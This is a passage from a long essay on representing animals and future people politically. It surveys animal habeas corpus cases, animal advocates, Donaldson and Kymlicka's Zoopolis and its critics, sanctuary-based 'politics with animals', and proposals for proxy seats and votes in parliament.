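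Later courts agreed with the majority. In January 2025 Colorado's supreme court ruled 6–0 against the organisation in a case about five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, because an elephant is not a person under the state's habeas corpus law. In October 2025 Michigan's court of appeals rejected a similar case about seven chimpanzees.

### Estrellita and Ecuador's ombudsman

Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, which made its judges more receptive. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived for 18 years with a librarian, Ana Beatriz Burbano. In 2019 officials seized the monkey, because keeping wild animals is illegal, and took her to a zoo, where she died within about a month. Burbano did not know that Estrellita had died when she applied for habeas corpus to get her back.

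On 27 January 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that individual wild animals can hold rights under the constitution's protection of nature. The Nonhuman Rights Project and Harvard's animal law programme had submitted arguments together. The judges found that the officials had violated Estrellita's rights by moving her without considering what she needed. They found that Burbano, who had brought the case, had also violated her rights, because a wild monkey should never have lived in a house.

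The court gave the ombudsman's office, which normally defends human rights, six months to draft a law on animal rights, and the National Assembly two years to pass it. The office delivered a bill in 2022, but a court has little power to make a parliament vote on one. The president dissolved the Assembly in 2023, and the deadline passed in 2024 without a law.

| Advocate | Chosen by | Mandate | Strongest power |
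|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich's lawyer | Cantonal government, from animal groups' proposals | The injured animal's rights in criminal cases | Appealing against dropped cases and light penalties |
| Connecticut's advocates | The judge, case by case | "The interests of justice" for cats and dogs | Making recommendations to the judge |
| Animal Sentience Committee | The environment secretary | Effects of policy on sentient animals | Making ministers answer in parliament |
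| Nonhuman Rights Project | Itself | Legal rights for selected animals | Starting a court case |
| Ecuador's ombudsman | A state council on citizen participation | Drafting an animal rights law | Submitting a bill |

### Whether self-appointed advocates serve the animal

The Bronx Zoo accused the Nonhuman Rights Project of exploiting the zoo's elephants to advance its own cause. In 2018 an American appeals court made a similar complaint about the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). PETA had sued a photographer on behalf of Naruto, a macaque who had taken pictures of himself with the photographer's camera. PETA settled with the photographer and tried to drop the appeal. The judges refused, and remarked that PETA seemed to be using Naruto as a pawn for its ideological goals.

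The suspicion is reasonable, because an organisation that wants a precedent has a reason to choose a famous elephant over a more miserable but less appealing animal, and to keep fighting when a quiet agreement with the zoo might help the elephant sooner. Donors can stop giving if they lose interest, while the elephant has no way to punish the organisation. Vink lists abuse of power by representatives among the main problems that any scheme for representing animals must solve.

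Defenders of such advocates can reply that courts test their claims publicly. The zoo's staff gave evidence that Happy was healthy and that a move might distress her, and the organisation had to answer that evidence. A self-appointed advocate also has no power over the animal unless a judge grants it, whereas a guardian can make decisions without asking anyone.

This works only when the court considers what is good for the animal. New York's highest court never decided whether Happy would be better off in a sanctuary, because it ruled that she had no right to bring the case. The Zurich judge did consider the facts about the pike, and Goetschel lost. Public appointment doesn't remove the problem, since Goetschel had spent years campaigning for animals before the canton chose him. But his employers could have replaced him with someone more cautious, while only the Nonhuman Rights Project can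 replace its lawyers.

### Evidence that animals' lives improved

None of the figures from Zurich measures how animals lived. More convictions could mean better protection, more cruelty or more reports. The members of parliament who wanted to abolish the lawyer's post argued that officials settle about three quarters of cases outside the criminal courts, where vets can work out solutions with the owners. They said this helps animals more than prosecution does.

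They had a point about owners who are merely overwhelmed. But trying to settle matters with the owner can fail for years. According to Welt der Tiere's *Gesetze sind nur so gut wie ihr Vollzug* (2026), officials had recorded regular breaches at a farm in Hefenhofen, in the neighbouring canton of Thurgau, for 15 years before the case became a national scandal in 2017. An independent lawyer with a right of appeal might have forced the case into court earlier.

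The Connecticut judge's ban on keeping dogs probably protected some animals, though nobody can tell whether he would have imposed it without the student. The British committee can improve animals' lives only if ministers change policy, and its influence is hard to separate from that of campaigners and scientists. Happy stayed at the Bronx Zoo after the ruling, and Estrellita had died before her case began.

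A self-appointed group in Argentina won the clearest benefit for an individual animal. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone in a concrete enclosure since her companions died. In 2017 she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil that housed other chimpanzees.

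## Animals as citizens in Donaldson and Kymlicka's Zoopolis

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson, a Canadian writer on animals, and Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher known for his work on minority rights, proposed that ordinary politics should include finding out how animals would like to live. Zurich's animal lawyer and Connecticut's volunteers did not have that job, and entered a case after somebody had hurt an animal. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that dogs, cows and other domesticated animals should be citizens of the countries they live in, and that wild animals should have their own territories. Animals that live near people without belonging to anyone, such as crows and raccoons, would have a status in between.

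### From sentience to membership

Most theories of animal rights start from sentience. A being that can feel has a life that can go well or badly for it, and in the strongest versions this gives it rights to life and liberty that nobody may override for human benefit. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept this strong view, so their proposal would end the killing of animals for meat, however well farmers treat them.

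But they think sentience explains only part of what people owe to animals. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, compare wolves with dogs, which are domesticated wolves and have the same intrinsic moral status. Someone who leaves a wolf alone in a forest in January has treated it properly, while someone who leaves a pet dog there has abandoned it. The difference lies in what people have done to dogs over thousands of years. The argument from there to citizenship has five steps:

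1. Every sentient animal has basic rights, as every human being does.
2. Human beings also have rights that depend on membership. A tourist and a citizen have the same right not to be tortured, but only the citizen has a right to stay for good.
3. People brought domesticated animals into their society, bred them to depend on human care and put them to work. These animals are therefore already members of it, though only as a subordinate caste.
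4. When a society has brought in human beings as a caste, for example as slaves, justice requires it to accept them and their descendants as full members. Sending them away would not be enough.
5. Citizenship is the legal form of full membership, so domesticated animals should have it.

In *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, the American legal philosopher William Edmundson describes two dead ends that Donaldson and Kymlicka wanted to avoid. Some defenders of animal rights think that keeping domesticated animals is always exploitation, and conclude that people should let these animals die out. For wild animals, a narrow right to be left alone does not protect them from habitat loss, while a broad right to life seems to require people to protect every rabbit from foxes.

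### Citizens, denizens and sovereign nations

As citizens, domesticated animals would have a right to health care, safe working conditions, retirement and rescue in disasters. During Hurricane Katrina, officials told people leaving New Orleans to abandon their pets. A later federal law required emergency services to prepare to rescue companion animals, but not farm animals.

Animal citizens would have duties too. A duty of civility would allow people to train dogs not to bite or jump up at strangers. A duty to contribute would allow some work, as long as it suits the animal. For example, Kymlicka and Donaldson think sheep could graze around solar panels, since they would be eating grass anyway.

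Donaldson and Kymlicka call animals such as raccoons and crows liminal. Donaldson distinguishes them from wild animals in *Where politics fails* by imagining that every human vanishes overnight. This would be very good for the orcas off British Columbia and probably bad for the raccoons of Toronto, which have adapted to human buildings. Donaldson and Kymlicka would make liminal animals denizens, residents who may stay but do not belong to the shared society. People would have to consider them when designing roads and buildings, but could still lock away food and keep them out of houses.

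Wild animals would have sovereignty, which protects a community against invasion, colonisation and rule by outsiders. Critics asked how lions and gazelles could form a community. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that sovereignty is a tool for protecting ways of life that depend on a particular place, and animals that eat each other can still need the same reef or forest. The sovereign unit would therefore be a habitat with many species, and people could not extend their roads, mines or settlements into it.

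In the imaginary valley, a herd of dairy cows would be citizens, the crows on the care home's roof would be denizens, and the salmon would belong to a foreign nation whose territory includes the river. The government would have to treat the dam as an incursion into that territory. Donaldson writes that orcas would in effect have a veto over human activity in their waters. But orcas cannot assess a proposal, so people would have to decide when the orcas had refused one.

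### Residence, inclusion and agency

Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, sets out the three parts of citizenship in *Zoopolis* as rights. The first is residence, the right to live in a country and remain there. It would forbid people to expel domesticated animals that had become inconvenient, or to force them to live wild. The second is inclusion in the people for whom the state acts, so lawmakers must count the animals' good as part of the public good. The third is political agency, a say in the rules.

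A newborn baby can have residence and inclusion without doing anything. Agency is harder to show in animals, since they cannot state an opinion about a rule. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on dependent agency, the idea behind supported decision-making, and particularly on the work of the American philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers. A helper who knows a person's gestures, sounds and expressions can work out what matters to them, even if they cannot put it into words.

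Donaldson and Kymlicka think people can do this for domesticated animals because domestication works only with animals that can trust people and communicate with them. In experiments in Budapest, people could tell from recordings what kind of situation a dog had been barking in. Dogs also learn rules, such as leaving strangers' picnics alone. A helper could learn far less from salmon, which is one reason the authors do not propose citizenship for them.

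### Why Bill refused a new partner

Kymlicka and Donaldson's main example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who had ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. In 2012 Lou injured his leg. The college tried to yoke Bill with another ox, but Bill would not work with it. The college then decided to slaughter Bill and Lou and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby animal sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused. It argued that retired oxen would keep eating and producing greenhouse gases without replacing a tractor, and that the move would distress them so much that they would be better off dead.

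A helper who wanted to give Bill a say would start with his refusal. Kymlicka and Donaldson interpret it as a clear wish to retire with Lou, and cite photographs of the two lying together in a field shortly before Lou's death. They dismiss the college's claim about the stress of moving as self-interested projection. They are probably right about the college, which had already decided what it wanted to do with the oxen.

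But their own reading also goes beyond the evidence. Bill had shown only that he would not pull beside a particular ox at a particular time. He might have missed Lou, disliked the newcomer, or found that a yoke adjusted for Lou now hurt his neck. He might have accepted the newcomer after a few weeks in the same pasture. An interpreter who loves animals and dislikes farm work will tend to take the refusal as a request for retirement, just as relatives tend to mistake their own wishes for a patient's.

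A more careful interpreter would change one thing at a time. The staff could fit a new yoke, try several partners, or ask Bill to pull a light cart alone. They could also leave the gate between the yard and the pasture open in the mornings and record whether he came to the plough, first with Lou in the pasture and then with her or him out of sight. Someone with no stake in the result should write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. If Bill came to the yard whenever the yoke fitted well, the retirement explanation would be wrong. A daughter deciding for an unconscious patient cannot run such tests, so in this respect an ox is easier to represent.

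These tests would not catch every error. An animal can choose only among the options people think of offering. Kymlicka and Donaldson ask whether Bill and Lou might have preferred mowing meadows or taking turnips to market, and nobody had tried to find out. They also note that animals whom people ignore eventually stop trying to communicate, so a quiet animal may not be content. No experiment could have shown whether Bill preferred a sanctuary to slaughter, because he understood neither. The judgement that he would be better off alive is about his interests, and the interpreter has to make it for him.

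People can also read an animal's wishes correctly and still not know whether to grant them. *Zoopolis* calls cats a special challenge because they have to eat meat. A cat that sits by the door at dusk plainly wants to go out, but the birds in the garden are denizens with a right to life. A proxy for the cat would ask for the door to be opened, and someone else would have to speak for the birds.

### How citizenship differs from wardship

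Donaldson and Kymlicka oppose wardship, the alternative to citizenship in which people protect animals without asking them anything. They find this attitude in much research on animal welfare. Scientists might measure whether pigs have lower levels of a stress hormone in pens or in stalls, but they take it for granted that the pigs are there to be fattened and slaughtered for meat. Under a citizenship model, researchers would start by asking whether pigs want any relationship with people and, if so, what kind.

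Citizenship would also let animals try leaving human society. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that most horses, if given safe and gradual opportunities, would spend less time with people and more with other horses. They expect many dogs to seek more human company, and add that individuals would differ. These predictions can be tested, which is unusual in political philosophy.

In *Doing Politics with Animals* (2025), Donaldson told Meijer that wardship stems from what the political theorist Stacy Clifford Simplican calls the capacity contract. If political authority comes from an agreement among people who can reason about it, those people govern everyone who cannot. They may govern kindly, but the governed have no way to change the terms.

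Edmundson doubts that citizenship changes much. Animals will not vote or sit in parliament, so a trustee will have to look after their interests, and non-citizens can legally have trustees too. He also questions whether belonging to a society gives a right to citizenship. Under the theory, an American who has lived in London for years and has many British friends has no moral right to British nationality, so he asks why a Boston terrier should have one. Defenders of animal citizenship can answer that the American came by choice and can go home, while the terrier has no other society to return to. They would find it harder to dismiss Edmundson's simpler suggestion that if people wronged animals by breeding them to be dependent, the duty to care for them follows directly from that wrong.

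Citizenship widens what a proxy may ask for. A guardian responsible for a farmed pig's welfare can request more straw, but someone helping the pig as a citizen can also ask why it is on the farm at all. A legislature could give a guardian this wider mandate without using the word "citizen", but it would be less likely to think of doing so.

### Whether animals are political agents

Christopher Hinchcliffe, one of the theory's earliest critics, argued in 2015 that animals lack the autonomy that citizenship requires. In *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* (Hooley, 2018), Dan Hooley agrees that domesticated animals are not political agents, since none of them seems able to reflect on the shape of society. But he thinks they are citizens, because infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens without being responsible political agents, and he finds no consistent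 way to include all these people while excluding dogs. He also points out that ancient Rome gave some of the peoples it absorbed citizenship without the vote.

Donaldson and Kymlicka anticipated this objection in *Zoopolis*, where they wrote that domesticated animals would still be citizens through residence and inclusion if readers rejected the claim about agency. But they have not given up that claim. In the interview with Meijer, Donaldson says that critics think of agency as a conscious intention to change political relationships. She prefers the political theorist Sharon Krause's definition, "the affirmation of one's subjective existence through concrete action in the world".

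Donaldson's main example is a troop of olive baboons whose most aggressive males died of tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative. Young males who joined from other troops picked up the new habits, which lasted after all the original survivors had died. This is good evidence that animals can maintain a way of living together and pass it on, but weaker evidence for citizenship, because baboons dealing with other baboons do not have to influence a human council.

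In practice, the disagreement with Hooley is small, since he also wants people to seek out animals' preferences and respond to them. It matters more for what would count as success. A guardian who always guessed animals' interests correctly but never consulted them would succeed fully if animals have only interests, but would still wrong them if they are agents.

Nurse and Ryland (2013), in *A Question of Citizenship*, object to the duties. They see merit in the theory but call it human-centred because it requires people to suppress animals' natural behaviour. Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that wolves also teach their young to behave, and that rules are fair if they let every member of the society flourish. That standard is reasonable, but people would both write the rules and judge whether the animals were flourishing under them.

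In the tradition of Plato and Rousseau, citizens can govern themselves because they have learned to restrain their appetites. The political theorist Emma Planinc argues that people who share citizenship with animals may come to value this restraint less, which would make tyranny more likely. Plato complained that in very free cities even the horses and donkeys bumped into anyone who did not get out of their way.

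Donaldson and Kymlicka (2014), in *Unruly Beasts*, answer that human citizens mostly behave well out of habit and fellow feeling, which many social animals share. Bill and Lou were strong enough to crush a student against a wall, but the college trusted them to be careful. They add that the worst human injustices came from ideas, such as racial purity, that people used to suppress their compassion. They also accept that a society sometimes has to reconsider its habits through reasoned argument, as the United States did with slavery. Their answer is a good one about everyday conduct, but only the human citizens could take part in that kind of argument.

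### Group membership and suffering in the wild

Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist at Sheffield, objects to basing animals' rights on the group they belong to. He thinks rights should depend on an individual's interests, and a wild deer has as much interest in its health as a cow. If people could spare wild animals a slow death by putting medicine in their waterhole, he doesn't think the animals' being outside human society is a reason to withhold it. He also thinks wild animals need political representatives more than pets do, since people are even more likely to overlook them. Martha Nussbaum takes a similar view in *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, where she rejects excluding wild animals from citizenship.

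Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that a public health system depends on its members accepting check-ups, vaccinations and limits on risky behaviour, which people could impose on wild animals only by capturing them. They think a reef fish gains a great deal from a collective right to keep people off its reef, but little from an individual right to roam the world. They accept, however, that wild animals need political representation when human decisions affect them, and they allow help that leaves the animals' way of life intact. The medicine in the waterhole might well count as such help, so the two sides are closer on particular cases than in theory.

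The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta raises a more serious problem in *Zoopolis, Interventions and the State of Nature* (2013). He argues that most wild animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die in pain soon after birth. He compares nature to a failed state, where outsiders have good reason to intervene.

Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that ending hunger and predation would mean keeping each species in its own enclosure, which would turn nature into a zoo. They point out that some countries have murder rates almost 100 times higher than others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. Hondurans also care about running their own lives, and Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals do too.

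The comparison fits elephants much better than salmon. Most Hondurans live to adulthood, but in a stable salmon population, only about two of the thousands of eggs a female lays survive to breed, on average. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many animals of such species have little chance of flourishing in the wild, but reply that saving them would destroy the freedom of those that do flourish. A proxy who defends the salmon's sovereignty is speaking mainly for the few that grow up. If newly hatched fish can suffer, which is uncertain, a proxy for all the salmon might ask for something quite different from a river free from human interference. Horta's objection shows that sovereignty is a poor guide to what most of these animals need, though it does not show that people could intervene without making things worse.

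### Whose institutions?

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, who has worked with First Nations in Canada's Yukon, argued in 2016 that northern Indigenous people might not want to live in Zoopolis. Many hunters there regard animals as persons who give themselves to people and are owed respect in return. Citizenship and sovereignty are ideas from European states, which used them to take control of Indigenous land. Zoopolis would also forbid the hunting that these relationships with animals depend on.

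Donaldson and Kymlicka have moved some way towards this criticism. In *Scale Political* (2026), they call support for decolonisation a fundamental test of any politics between species. They take two Indigenous treaties from the Great Lakes region as models. The Dish With One Spoon commits peoples who share a territory to leave enough for one another. The Two Row Wampum, from 1613, depicts Dutch settlers and the Haudenosaunee travelling down one river in separate boats, neither steering the other's. They point out that Indigenous peoples of the region regard animals as parties to the treaties.

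But these treaties have never required people to stop hunting. In *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) observes that Donaldson and Kymlicka would limit harm to animals far more than any of these Indigenous groups ever has. He worries that the heaviest burdens would fall on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, who depend most on the land. Donaldson and Kymlicka can borrow the treaties' way of sharing a territory, but they cannot use the treaties to support the ban on killing, so Nadasdy's main objection still stands.

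The Dutch philosopher Eva Meijer, who is sympathetic to the project, has a related complaint. In *Zoopolis*, people designed the categories, decided which animals belonged in each, and wrote the rights that went with them. Meijer thinks people must challenge human superiority at every level, including in existing political systems, although she also sees some promise in those systems. *Animals and the State*, a chapter of her *When Animals Speak*, points out that powerful groups have used claims of sovereignty to justify ruling other people's land. Donaldson later told her that the word "sovereignty" had been unhelpful, because readers took it as a defence of the modern nation state. Donaldson and Kymlicka now write about collective self-government.

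### Politics with animals at the farm sanctuary

In their second book on the subject, *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish politics that people conduct on behalf of animals from politics by animals and politics with animals. Baboons settling how to live together are engaged in politics by animals. Politics with animals applies when people and domesticated animals share a society, and people have to learn to make its rules together with the animals.

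Donaldson and Kymlicka argue in *Political Animals*, the opening essay of an online debate about the book, that animals can take part in politics only in small communities where everybody knows everybody, because animals deal with one another face to face and learn from experience. They call such a community an agora, after the public square of an ancient Greek city. They would keep parliaments, but they think the agora should be central to a reformed democracy.

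Their model is a sanctuary for animals rescued from farms. The staff provide a large and varied piece of land, carefully introduce groups of animals to one another, and map where the animals go and whom they spend time with. They treat repeated behaviour as a proposal. If the goats keep climbing onto the hay store, the staff might build them something better to climb and see whether they use it. Residents of real sanctuaries have asked in this way for larger ponds, more heated shelters and more woodland. The staff also watch how the animals share space, calm quarrels and receive newcomers, so that the human rules can build on the animals' own rules.

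The theory's best answer to how anyone would know whether a proxy is faithful is to watch how the animals respond. If staff wrongly guess that goats want a climbing frame, they soon see the goats ignoring it. The mistake does little harm, and the staff can try something else. Over the years they build up a record of which guesses were right. Proxies for unconscious patients or future people never get such a record.

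The sanctuary is much weaker on who appoints and removes the proxy. Its founders appointed themselves, and the animals cannot dismiss them. They also control the fences and the food, and decide when a vet should end an animal's life. Many sanctuaries prevent breeding because each birth would take a place from another rescued animal. This is a major decision, and most residents would probably not make it for themselves. An outsider who visited regularly and could inspect the records and call in another vet would be a useful check.

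Zoopolis also discusses microboards, an idea from the disability movement in which a small group of people who know a disabled person well help that person run their life. Several people watching the same ox could correct one another's interpretations of its behaviour, but if they all share the same view of farming, they might also make the same mistake.

### Bauböck on political equality

The Austrian political theorist Rainer Bauböck replied in the same debate, hosted by the citizenship research network GLOBALCIT, with *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* He accepts that animals are social and political beings and may be people's moral equals, but doubts that they can be political equals. Women, workers and migrants wanted citizenship both to have their interests taken into account and to take part in making laws on equal terms. Taking part in this way requires skills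 that people can learn but cows cannot.

Bauböck agrees that people and animals in a sanctuary can treat each other as equals. But the state decides whether the sanctuary may exist, how much land it can have and what it may do with its animals. Human citizens vote at every level, from the town council to the national parliament, while animals would have a say only at the lowest level. Institutions in which animals have no part would still make the decisions that most affect their lives. He also warns against making national politics more personal and emotional to suit animals, since formal rules and divided powers protect people from authoritarian leaders.

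Bauböck's main point still applies even though Donaldson and Kymlicka never asked for the agora to replace parliament. If the agora decides on ponds and shelters while parliament decides on slaughter, animals have a say only in the smaller matters. He finds denizenship more convincing because it allows different species to share a territory fairly without implying that they govern it together. Denizenship may also describe more accurately what domesticated animals could have at the national level.

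### From one sanctuary to millions of animals

Governments make rules for far more animals than any sanctuary could hold. A law on laying hens may affect tens of millions of birds that nobody will know as individuals. Donaldson herself has said that turning shared experience with animals into something more systemic is "the real challenge of animal politics". The remark is quoted at the start of *Zoolondopolis*, a fictional history of animal democracy in London.

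Sanctuary records could show what similar individuals choose, as surveys do for a patient preference predictor. If hens of several breeds, at several sanctuaries, regularly walk past a heated shed to roost in trees, legislators have some evidence of what hens in general prefer. Sanctuaries can also reveal preferences that laboratory tests miss, because a researcher who offers a hen only two kinds of flooring won't learn that she prefers to roost in a tree.

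The sample is poor, however. Rescued hens are often older than those on farms, and some have injuries or habits from their earlier lives. The staff also hope for particular results. Kymlicka and Donaldson insist that animals choose as individuals and not as specimens of a species, so it is risky to base a single rule on the average. A law could partly avoid this problem by requiring farmers to give animals choices instead of fixed conditions. For example, it could make farmers leave a door open so that each hen can decide whether to stay indoors. This resembles the Israeli commissioner's policy of keeping options open for future generations, except that the hens can use the options at once.

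Such a law would improve farming without ending it, and Donaldson and Kymlicka object to research that improves animals' lives only within the role people have given them. Their method is therefore easiest to apply on a large scale to reforms they consider inadequate. Hens also cannot show by their choices whether farmers should keep breeding millions of them, or how much more people should pay for eggs.

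In the valley, the farmer could find out where the cows would prefer to graze once the reservoir filled, and the planners could buy that land. But the planners couldn't use the cows' or the salmon's choices to determine whether the electricity was worth flooding the valley.

The Italian philosopher Paola Cavalieri would rather support animals' resistance than try to include them in politics. Bauböck replies that human power over animals is so great that only democratic majorities can change how people treat them. If he is right, sanctuaries may help the millions of animals on farms most by changing visitors' minds. Sanctuaries' records could also reach officials directly. For example, Britain's Animal Sentience Committee could cite them in a report that ministers would have to answer in parliament. Independent scientists should check the records first, since the people who keep them usually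 already have firm views on farming.

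## Reserved seats and proxy votes in parliament

Some theorists want proxies for animals and future people to sit in parliaments and vote on laws, because parliaments make many of the decisions that matter most to both groups. No national parliament has created such seats. The closest real comparison is a Dutch party that campaigns for animals and has won seats in ordinary elections.

### Four proposals for animals

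Magaña (2022), in *The Political Representation of Nonhuman Animals*, surveyed four kinds of reform, which he also discussed in an interview for The Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?* They tackle different weaknesses of ordinary politics:

- Reserved seats would go to representatives of animals, such as members of an animal rights party. Animals would then have some votes in parliament even if few human voters cared about them.
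- New electoral rules would give such a party more influence. They would help where sympathetic voters exist but are too few or too scattered to win seats.
- An ombudsman would protect animals' interests from an independent office, so that someone had the job of noticing when a ministry harmed them. Similar offices for future generations have a mixed record, and politicians have closed several of them.
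- Citizens' assemblies would ask ordinary people to study a question and advise legislators, as an Irish assembly on biodiversity loss did in 2022. They would help if voters neglect animals mainly because they seldom think about them.

Magaña wants reform to make disregarding animals more politically damaging for politicians. Donaldson cites Dan Lyons, who similarly thinks lobbying for animals fails because government has no "receptors" for it. An ombudsman's report on neglect damages a government only if journalists or voters take it up, whereas a vote against the government in a close division damages it at once. Magaña would start with mammals, whose claims are widely accepted, and leave whether to include ants and lobsters to later evidence and debate.

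### Why seats cannot follow numbers

In 1983, the American philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren made an early case for representing future people. As Vink recounts, they argued that someone can represent people who give no instructions, as long as the representative's judgements about their interests are "better than random".

This standard is easy to meet. Meeting it shows that representation is possible, but not whether the proxy's judgement is good enough to deserve a vote.

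Kavka and Warren rejected giving future people seats in proportion to their numbers. Nobody knows how many there will be, and on any reasonable estimate their proxies would vastly outnumber everyone else's representatives. If a parliament counted only the next five generations, each as large as the present one, living people would have one seat in six. Proportional seats for animals would leave people with an even smaller share. Justice Everywhere, a political philosophy blog, puts the number of wild animals alone in the trillions. If there were only one trillion, the world's eight billion people would get about one seat in a hundred.

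Vink also thinks there is a principled reason to give animals fewer seats. Human citizens bring opinions and long-term plans to politics and keep the government running, while animals bring only interests. This is a good reason for people to run the parliament, but a weaker one for limiting animals' share of the votes, because the proxies who cast those votes would be people with opinions and plans. If seats aren't allocated proportionally, though, any number is somewhat arbitrary.

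### Dobson's proxy electorate

The British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that some seats in parliament should belong to future generations. Their holders would have the same powers as other members, so they could introduce bills and vote on every law. Dobson did not say how many seats there should be. Ekeli assumes 5% or 10% for the sake of argument in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016).

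Dobson proposed a proxy electorate, a group of living people who would vote on behalf of people not yet born. He considered drawing this electorate at random from the population but feared that ordinary citizens would favour their own generation. He chose what he called the environmental sustainability lobby because it was used to thinking about the future. Its members would elect the proxy representatives, and only members could stand as candidates. Dobson admitted that the lobby was hard to define. Ekeli takes it to mean environmental groups and their members.

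The design has an advantage over a commissioner appointed by ministers, because people who care about the future can vote out a proxy who neglects it. This works only if those people's politics match the interests of future people. Ekeli points out that future people also have a stake in pensions and public debt, on which environmentalists have no special knowledge. Even on the environment, the right policy may be one that environmentalists dislike. Some people think that genetically modified crops are the best way to feed a larger population in a warmer climate, but many environmental organisations oppose them. A proxy who supported the crops might well lose the next election, even if the crops would benefit people in a hundred years.

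Dobson's plan also gives environmentalists two votes each, one for the present and one for the future, while everyone else gets one. He suggested that they could give up their ordinary vote, and thought they might accept this because a vote for future generations is largely a vote for the present politics they already prefer. That may be true, but in saying so he concedes much of the objection about their politics.

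Votes would still be unequal if the people who elect the future's seats gave up their ordinary vote. Suppose that a country has ten million voters, of whom 500,000 belong to environmental groups, and that its parliament has 90 ordinary seats and ten for the future. Each future seat would represent 50,000 environmentalists, while each ordinary seat would represent about 106,000 other voters. The votes would weigh the same only if the future had five of the hundred seats. But the same people could win five seats by forming a party in a proportional election, so the reform would add little to the future's representation.

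### Ekeli's two alternatives

Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, tried to keep the seats without privileging one movement. His 2005 design, summarised in *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009), would reserve about 5% of seats for representatives of future people and give every citizen a second vote to fill them. Anyone who cared about future people could found a party to compete for these seats. This treats voters equally, but it relies on the short-sighted electorate that Dobson wanted to avoid. Ekeli himself asks whether voters would think about future people when they cast the second vote.

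*Political Representation of Nature* (2024), by the German association Planetary Democrats, combines the two approaches. Every voter in the European Union would have a second vote for a Nature Parliament, but environmental organisations would nominate the candidates, choosing people from outside their own ranks. The parliament would start with 80 seats, ten for each of eight groups, which include animals, fungi, rocks and ice. At first it could only give opinions and request investigations. It would later grow to 400 seats and have the final say on laws about relations between species. Those laws could cover nearly all farming and building, so a great deal would depend on how the EU's Court of Justice settled disputes about which parliament was responsible.

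In his later work, Ekeli gives up special seats. He proposes instead that any third of the members of parliament could delay a bill until after the next election if they believed it would seriously harm future people, or demand a referendum on it one to two years later. They would first have to make a plausible case for the harm, which the bill's supporters would then have to rebut. If the two sides disagreed, a constitutional court could refuse the delay on the grounds that the case was weak or that the minority was using the delay as a tactic.

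Ekeli argues that this would restrain a short-sighted majority far more than a few extra votes would. A government would want to avoid delays, so it would have a reason to consult the minority before publishing a bill. The members who used the power would still answer to the whole electorate. Ekeli accepts that the rule fails when more than two thirds of the members are short-sighted.

It also has a bias that seems more serious. Members can use it to delay new laws, but future people often suffer from laws that already exist or from a failure to act. A third of the members could argue in good faith that a carbon tax would leave later generations poorer, and the court would then have to judge a dispute among economists while emissions continued.

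Tine Stein, a German political scientist, would give the power of delay to a separate ecological council. The legislature would elect its members for a single nine-year term, so they would not need to please voters. But Ekeli expects the parties to fill the council with their own supporters, and to try harder to do so the more power it has.

### Appointed proxies for animals

In *Animal Voting Rights*, the philosopher Ioan-Radu Motoarcă argues that animals should have votes (summarised in Oxford University Press's *Should animals have voting rights?*, 2024). People would vote on their behalf, but only on animal welfare issues such as farming, meat production, fishing and pet care. Motoarcă thinks animals have no stake in questions such as abortion. On disputed environmental policies, the proxies could abstain until scientists agreed, or vote for whatever they judged best for animals.

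Motoarcă appeals to the all-affected principle. He answers the objection that animals are not competent to vote by arguing that people would not agree on a test of competence even for humans. This reply does not show that proxies would use the animals' votes well.

A post on OUPblog explains why votes might achieve more than better welfare laws. Existing laws have not stopped people from killing tens of billions of animals a year. A vote is also a more modest demand than a ban on all harm, so it may meet less resistance. But the proposal would also let proxies vote for election candidates who promised, for example, to subsidise sheds for horses. Once elected, those candidates would vote on abortion and everything else, so the proxies' influence would no longer be limited to certain subjects.

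In *Representing Animals* (2024), Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Demin Duan reply to Motoarcă, whose proxies they describe as a neutral committee of scientific experts whom several parties appoint by agreement. They doubt that the committee would stay neutral. In Portugal, bullfighters say they are the bulls' true representatives, on the grounds that bulls enjoy a fight. Factory farmers could make a similar claim, and they have money to spend on persuading the parties. Parents may decide for a child because they know and love that child, but a committee has no such bond with the many animals it would represent.

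Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan's main argument starts from Motoarcă's claim that animals' interests are simple enough for proxies to identify. If so, they argue, a country could write those interests into its constitution, and the proxies would have nothing to add. If parliament votes on those interests instead, it puts basic rights at risk. They think nobody should vote on whether animals may live, just as nobody should vote on whether a minority may live. They would prefer to give animals a constitutional right not to suffer harm and mostly leave them alone.

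The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Even simple interests can conflict. A hen has an interest in going outdoors and in avoiding bird flu, and a constitution that protects both does not settle when a farmer should keep her indoors. Parliaments also vote on animals' lives already, so proxies would add votes to decisions that legislators make anyway. And a country whose parties would appoint bullfighters to the committee is unlikely to adopt a constitutional ban on harming bulls. Capture remains a danger, because a law would be harder to criticise if the animals' own proxies had supported it.

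| Design | Who chooses the proxies | Who may serve | Votes and subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson | Environmentalists | Environmentalists | An unspecified number of seats; all laws |
| Ekeli, 2005 | All voters, with a second vote | Candidates of parties for the future | About 5% of seats; all laws |
| Ekeli, later rule | No separate proxies | Ordinary members of parliament | No extra votes; a third can delay bills or force a referendum |
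| Motoarcă | Political parties, by agreement | Scientific experts | Votes on animal welfare only |
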